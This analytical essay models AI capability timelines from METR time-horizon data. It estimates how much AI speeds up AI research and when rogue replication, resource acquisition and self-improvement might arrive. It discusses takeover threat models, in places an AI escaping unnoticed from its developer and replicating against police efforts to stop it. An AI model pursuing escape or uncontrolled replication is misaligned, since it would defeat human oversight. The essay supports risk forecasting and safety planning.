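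An earlier acceleration shows how hard it is to separate such causes. Epoch AI dates it to the months when developers began training models to reason at length, did more reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power per answer. The one measure that did not accelerate came from a test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because extra attempts and running time produced part of the gain on the other measures, or because, as Epoch AI suggests, developers trained less for this kind of test.

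Spending and AI overlap as explanations. When a laboratory pays to run thousands of agents, it is buying AI labour, so a gain from that labour comes from both. Anthropic's models, for example, speed up research using Anthropic's chips and revenue. The objection therefore limits what METR's result can show about a system acting alone more than it refutes the result.

### Faster research with unreliable help

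AI can speed up research well before it can do research alone, because people can correct its failures. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. With success rate p, the expected time is

Hours = 0.5 + 6 × (1 − p)

Delegating saves time whenever p is above about 8%. At 35%, the rate OpenAI reported in October for unaided agents on tasks of this length, the average is 4.4 hours and the researcher works 1.4 times as fast. At 90%, the average is 1.1 hours and the researcher works more than five times as fast.

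In a project of ten such tasks, each of which depends on the one before, an agent with a 35% success rate cuts the expected time from 60 hours to 44 if a researcher repairs its failures. Without the researcher, and with one attempt at each task, the agent's chance of finishing the project is 0.35¹⁰, or about one in 36,000. Retries would help a lot if the agent could recognise its failures, but in the first case the researcher does this, by spending half an hour checking each task.

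Self-improvement without people therefore requires high long-horizon reliability, while accelerating research requires much less. To accelerate research, an agent only has to succeed often enough for its work to be worth checking. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Forecasters who wait for agents that can run a whole research programme would also miss this acceleration.

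### How quickly could the human share shrink?

If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, and people do the rest at their old speed, research as a whole speeds up by

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the work AI can do | AI 12 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 10.8 | 50 | 100 |

A 12-fold gain on about 45% of the work would produce the 1.7-fold acceleration that METR's figures attribute to AI. This is one way to reconcile the employees' estimates with METR's, though the employees may just have been wrong. Beyond that point, making AI faster at the same tasks achieves little, so further acceleration depends mainly on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks.

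The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this will happen very soon. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved founder Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

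The case for such a short timetable is that each advance helps produce the next. If AI has already doubled the pace, the next models should arrive sooner and take over more of the research, which would bring forward the models after them. METR saw no evidence of a shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would prevent further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

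The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate of the speed-up at one laboratory. If the true speed-up is 1.3 instead of 2, the feedback is much weaker. The trend in AI's share of the work is also a poor guide to the last part of it if people have kept the hardest tasks for themselves.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), speaking for himself and not for METR, argued that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, this increase implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output under every standard economic model he tried.

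A reader's comment on Kwa's argument points to a difficulty with the eightfold increase in code. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every result needs fixed amounts of code and other work. If coding became instantaneous, the researcher could do twice as much other work and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase means either that researchers now use code in place of other work, for example by running an experiment instead of thinking about whether to run it, or that much of the extra code is worth less than the old. Another reader described the second possibility from experience in product development, where the team could test ideas more quickly and cheaply but found good ones about as often as before.

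If choosing what to do becomes the bottleneck, longer horizons on software tasks will not remove it by themselves. METR's tests of judgement, on which models still do poorly, are then a better guide to how much of the work is left to people. In Kremer's model, people who choose well become more valuable as AI improves the rest of the work, so laboratories have a reason to keep them in charge of those choices even when AI could do an adequate job.

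An AI system could try to compensate for poor judgement by testing many research directions at small scale, without knowing beforehand which was best. If a full training run costs $400 million, testing 100 directions at a hundredth of the scale would cost as much as one more run. The method fails for ideas that work at small scale but not at full scale, or the reverse. It also doesn't protect against an error like Google's misplaced penalty, which can make a bad result look like the best of the hundred.

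## Would the keystone capabilities arrive together or one after another?

Suppose long-horizon reliability really is the binding requirement for replication, resource acquisition and self-improvement. The three could still arrive years apart, because each may need a different amount of it. If one capability needs a horizon of L₁ hours, another needs L₂, and the horizon doubles every T months, then

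Gap in months = T × log₂(L₂/L₁)

If one capability required a time horizon of 40 hours and another required 2,000 hours, about a working year, the second would take 5.6 more doublings to reach. The two lengths are only illustrations, since nobody has measured what any of the three capabilities requires. The two capabilities in this example would arrive about 20 months apart at METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, and about 39 months apart at the older doubling time of seven months. Starting from the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, horizons growing at the faster rate would reach 40 hours around January 2027 and 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028.

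This calculation treats every doubling as the same amount of progress. But Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so models crossed that fifteenfold range easily. Elsewhere in METR's data, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, but the tasks are all far shorter than 2,000 hours. Another fifteenfold range of almost equal difficulty between 40 and 2,000 hours would cut the gap to 1.7 doublings, or about six months.

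The calculation also assumes that every kind of work improves at the same rate, but Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to check. Suppose self-improvement requires a 2,000-hour horizon and follows the 3.6-month doubling trend, while resource acquisition requires only a 300-hour horizon but its horizon doubles every seven months. If both start at 27 hours, self-improvement would arrive first, after 22 months, and resource acquisition after 24.

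### Capabilities that arrive by degrees

A capability arrives gradually rather than on a single date, because an agent's chance of finishing a given project rises slowly. Under a constant hazard, an agent has a 10% chance of finishing a project 3.3 times as long as its 50% horizon, and a 90% chance of finishing one 0.15 times as long. For the chance of finishing the same project to rise from 10% to 90%, the horizon has to grow about 22-fold, which takes 4.5 doublings, or 16 months at the faster rate.

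If the hazard falls with length, the rise is slower. The Weibull formula divides the number of doublings by the shape parameter k, so at the typical AI value of 0.6 the same rise takes 7.4 doublings, or 27 months.

OpenAI's figures for its own agents show how gradual this can be. On tasks of four to eight hours, unaided success rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. If the success rate kept following a curve of this type at the same pace, it would take about 33 months to rise from 10% to 90%. This estimate does not depend on k, because with a flatter curve, the horizon must have grown faster to produce the observed rise.

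A slow rise makes it harder to say which of two capabilities came first. When agents can complete the 40-hour project 90% of the time, they would complete the 2,000-hour project only about once in 200 attempts if the hazard were constant. With k at 0.6, they would already complete it one time in three.

However, the falling hazard may reflect differences between tasks more than slow progress on each one, since METR's data mix easy and hard tasks of the same length. In that case, agents could go from mostly failing at a particular project to mostly succeeding in 16 months or less, and the flatter curve would describe forecasters' uncertainty about when that shift will begin.

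### How much failure a project can tolerate

A capability also arrives earlier if it remains useful when most attempts fail. For a project of length L that needs a success rate of p, the necessary 50% horizon is

h = L / (log₂(1/p))^(1/k)

The table applies this to the 2,000-hour project.

| Success rate the project needs | 50% horizon required, constant hazard | 50% horizon required, falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
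|---|---|---|
| 1% | 301 hours | 85 hours |
| 10% | 602 hours | 270 hours |
| 50% | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| 90% | 13,200 hours | 46,000 hours |
| 99% | 138,000 hours | 2.3 million hours |

With a constant hazard, a project that needs only 10% success becomes feasible 7.8 doublings before an equally long one that needs 99%, or 28 months at the faster rate. With a falling hazard, the gap is 13 doublings, or 47 months. Both gaps are larger than the 20 months between the 40-hour and 2,000-hour capabilities, so the required success rate can matter more than a fiftyfold difference in length. If the 2,000-hour project needs only 10% success and the 40-hour project needs 99%, the longer one becomes feasible first, by eight months with a constant hazard and 27 months with a falling one.

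Replication, resource acquisition and self-improvement may not arrive as three separate units, because some forms of a capability tolerate more mistakes than others. A population of copies can survive the loss of many copies, and a search for research ideas can succeed even if many of the ideas fail. Escaping unnoticed from a developer and running an expensive training run without supervision both allow few mistakes. The forms of replication and self-improvement that tolerate many mistakes could therefore arrive close together, and the forms that allow few could arrive much later.

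A 10% success rate is useful only if an AI system can try again after failing. It needs seven independent attempts for a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once, or 69 attempts if the success rate is 1%.

### When faster progress closes the gaps

Faster progress shortens the time between two capabilities, even though the number of doublings between them stays the same. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, the 20-month gap would shrink to 10 months. A safeguard that takes a year to develop after the first capability appears would be ready before the second if the gap were 20 months, but too late if it were 10.

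The doubling time could also keep falling. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, then n doublings take

3.6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

The 5.6 doublings then take 16 months instead of 20, and 13 doublings take 27 months instead of 47, so larger gaps shrink more. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because it would fit every later doubling into 36 months. But capabilities that look far apart on the present trend could arrive close together.

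Self-improvement is the most likely of the three to cause such an acceleration. Even partial self-improvement, with people still in charge, could make replication and resource acquisition arrive sooner. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the speed-up METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But she adds that faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace of progress.

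Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more confident that full automation of AI research will come soon than that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He thinks the doubling of progress at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments makes extra labour nearly useless, but the shortage could still slow progress later. If it does, the gaps will shrink less than a compounding formula suggests.

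### METR's judgements in 2025

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 and, in November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used the time horizon to assess at once the two dangers it considered the main precursors of an AI takeover. One was AI speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise causing a rapid intelligence explosion. The other was rogue replication. For GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, METR concluded that further development was very unlikely to produce either one, provided that the next improvement was no bigger than the step from o3 to GPT-5.

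In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR replaced this condition with a period of six months. It measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (range 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes). It then resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible horizons and growth rates, and assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release. The worst case, taken from the 97.5th percentile of the projections, was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed most other ways of extrapolating the trend would give horizons below 20 hours, which it judged too low for catastrophic risk from either danger.

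METR argued that reviewing and correcting AI-written code probably takes more than a tenth as long as writing it by hand, at least in some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require agents that need almost no checking. It argued separately that rogue replication would require reliability in much more complex operations, against fraud investigators and police trying to stop it. METR also treated benchmark results as a rough upper limit on what agents could do in the real world, where they usually did worse. Agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks were still making catastrophic errors when they stocked a vending machine or organised a simple party.

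METR also gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it five attempts between them at each of two projects that would take a person more than 20 hours, a stargazing program and a text adventure game. All ten attempts failed. This is good evidence against high reliability, but only weak evidence against occasional success, because if each attempt had a 10% chance of succeeding, all ten would still fail about a third of the time.

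### Has the horizon passed the level for concern?

METR was not yet worried by the 20-hour horizon in its report, and it didn't specify a horizon that would worry it. The closest figure to such a threshold is David Rein's 40-hour heuristic for AI research. The longest horizon that METR reported for public models in November 2026 was 27 hours, which is above 20 hours and about two months of growth below 40. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions an estimate by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's internal capability index, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

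But METR has changed its tasks since 2025, so these hours are not all on the same scale. If the 55% rise in GPT-5's horizon at the first revision also applied to longer horizons, 20 hours on the old tasks would be about 31 hours on the revised ones, and the 27-hour figure comes from a newer set still. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to METR's worst case for April 2026 two months early, though its 12-hour horizon was very uncertain. (The worst case was also a forecast for OpenAI's models only.)

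METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the GPT-5 evaluation a big step forward but warned that extending this way of judging risk to more capable models would take considerable work. METR's later assessments of rogue deployments inside AI companies and of AI's part in Anthropic's research used more direct evidence.

METR's conclusions also became less reassuring. In 2025 it thought a tenfold speed-up of researchers within six months was unlikely. A year later it found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based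 on what it expected from future models.

A doubling of progress can't be compared directly with METR's tenfold line from 2025, because the two figures measure different things. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of the progress and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Software ideas require both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the rate of new ideas through labour alone takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra estimates that it takes about four to nine times as much labour, then raises her estimate to roughly ten times because the easiest ideas are already gone.

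If this estimate is right, AI has sped up researchers at Anthropic to about METR's 2025 danger threshold while people still direct the work. The estimate is very uncertain, as Cotra acknowledges. Still, a form of self-improvement that tolerates failure seems to have produced a large speed-up before public models reached a 40-hour horizon.

### One measure for several dangers

Fithian reports that the statistician Jacob Steinhardt has compared METR's chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that alerted people to climate change. He also notes that the chart helped start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development, whose supporters included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. A single series that rises fairly steadily is useful because it gives some warning of several dangers at once, whereas a test of full replication might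 show only failures until shortly before a system succeeds. But unlike the Keeling Curve, which records a physical quantity, a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on the choice of tasks and people.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. He is right about work that allows few mistakes. To complete 40-hour projects 99% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 2,800 hours with a constant hazard and 46,000 hours with a falling one. An alarm set at a 50% horizon of 40 hours could therefore be years too early for a capability that allows few mistakes. The much shorter horizons on real work would make it earlier still.

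For work that tolerates failure, however, a 50% success rate is too high a threshold. Suppose somebody plans to raise the alarm when the 50% horizon reaches 2,000 hours, the length of the project they fear. On the present trend, that would happen in 22 months. But with a falling hazard, agents would reach a 10% chance of completing the project about 12 months from now and a 1% chance about six months from now, when the 50% horizon would be only 85 hours.

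Measurements of public models also lag behind what companies have. According to The Indian Express, unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026 were behind the recent acceleration at Anthropic. In 2025, METR allowed for a lag of 60 days, which seemed modest when horizons doubled every seven months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag means that companies' internal models have a horizon nearly 50% longer than public ones.

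A 10% horizon would give better warning of capabilities that tolerate failure, but it is harder to measure than the usual 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 10% horizon would be about 90 hours if the hazard is constant and 200 hours if it falls during the task. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks of 200 hours would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's work. Ten people would need about a year, and the horizon would double more than three times in that period.
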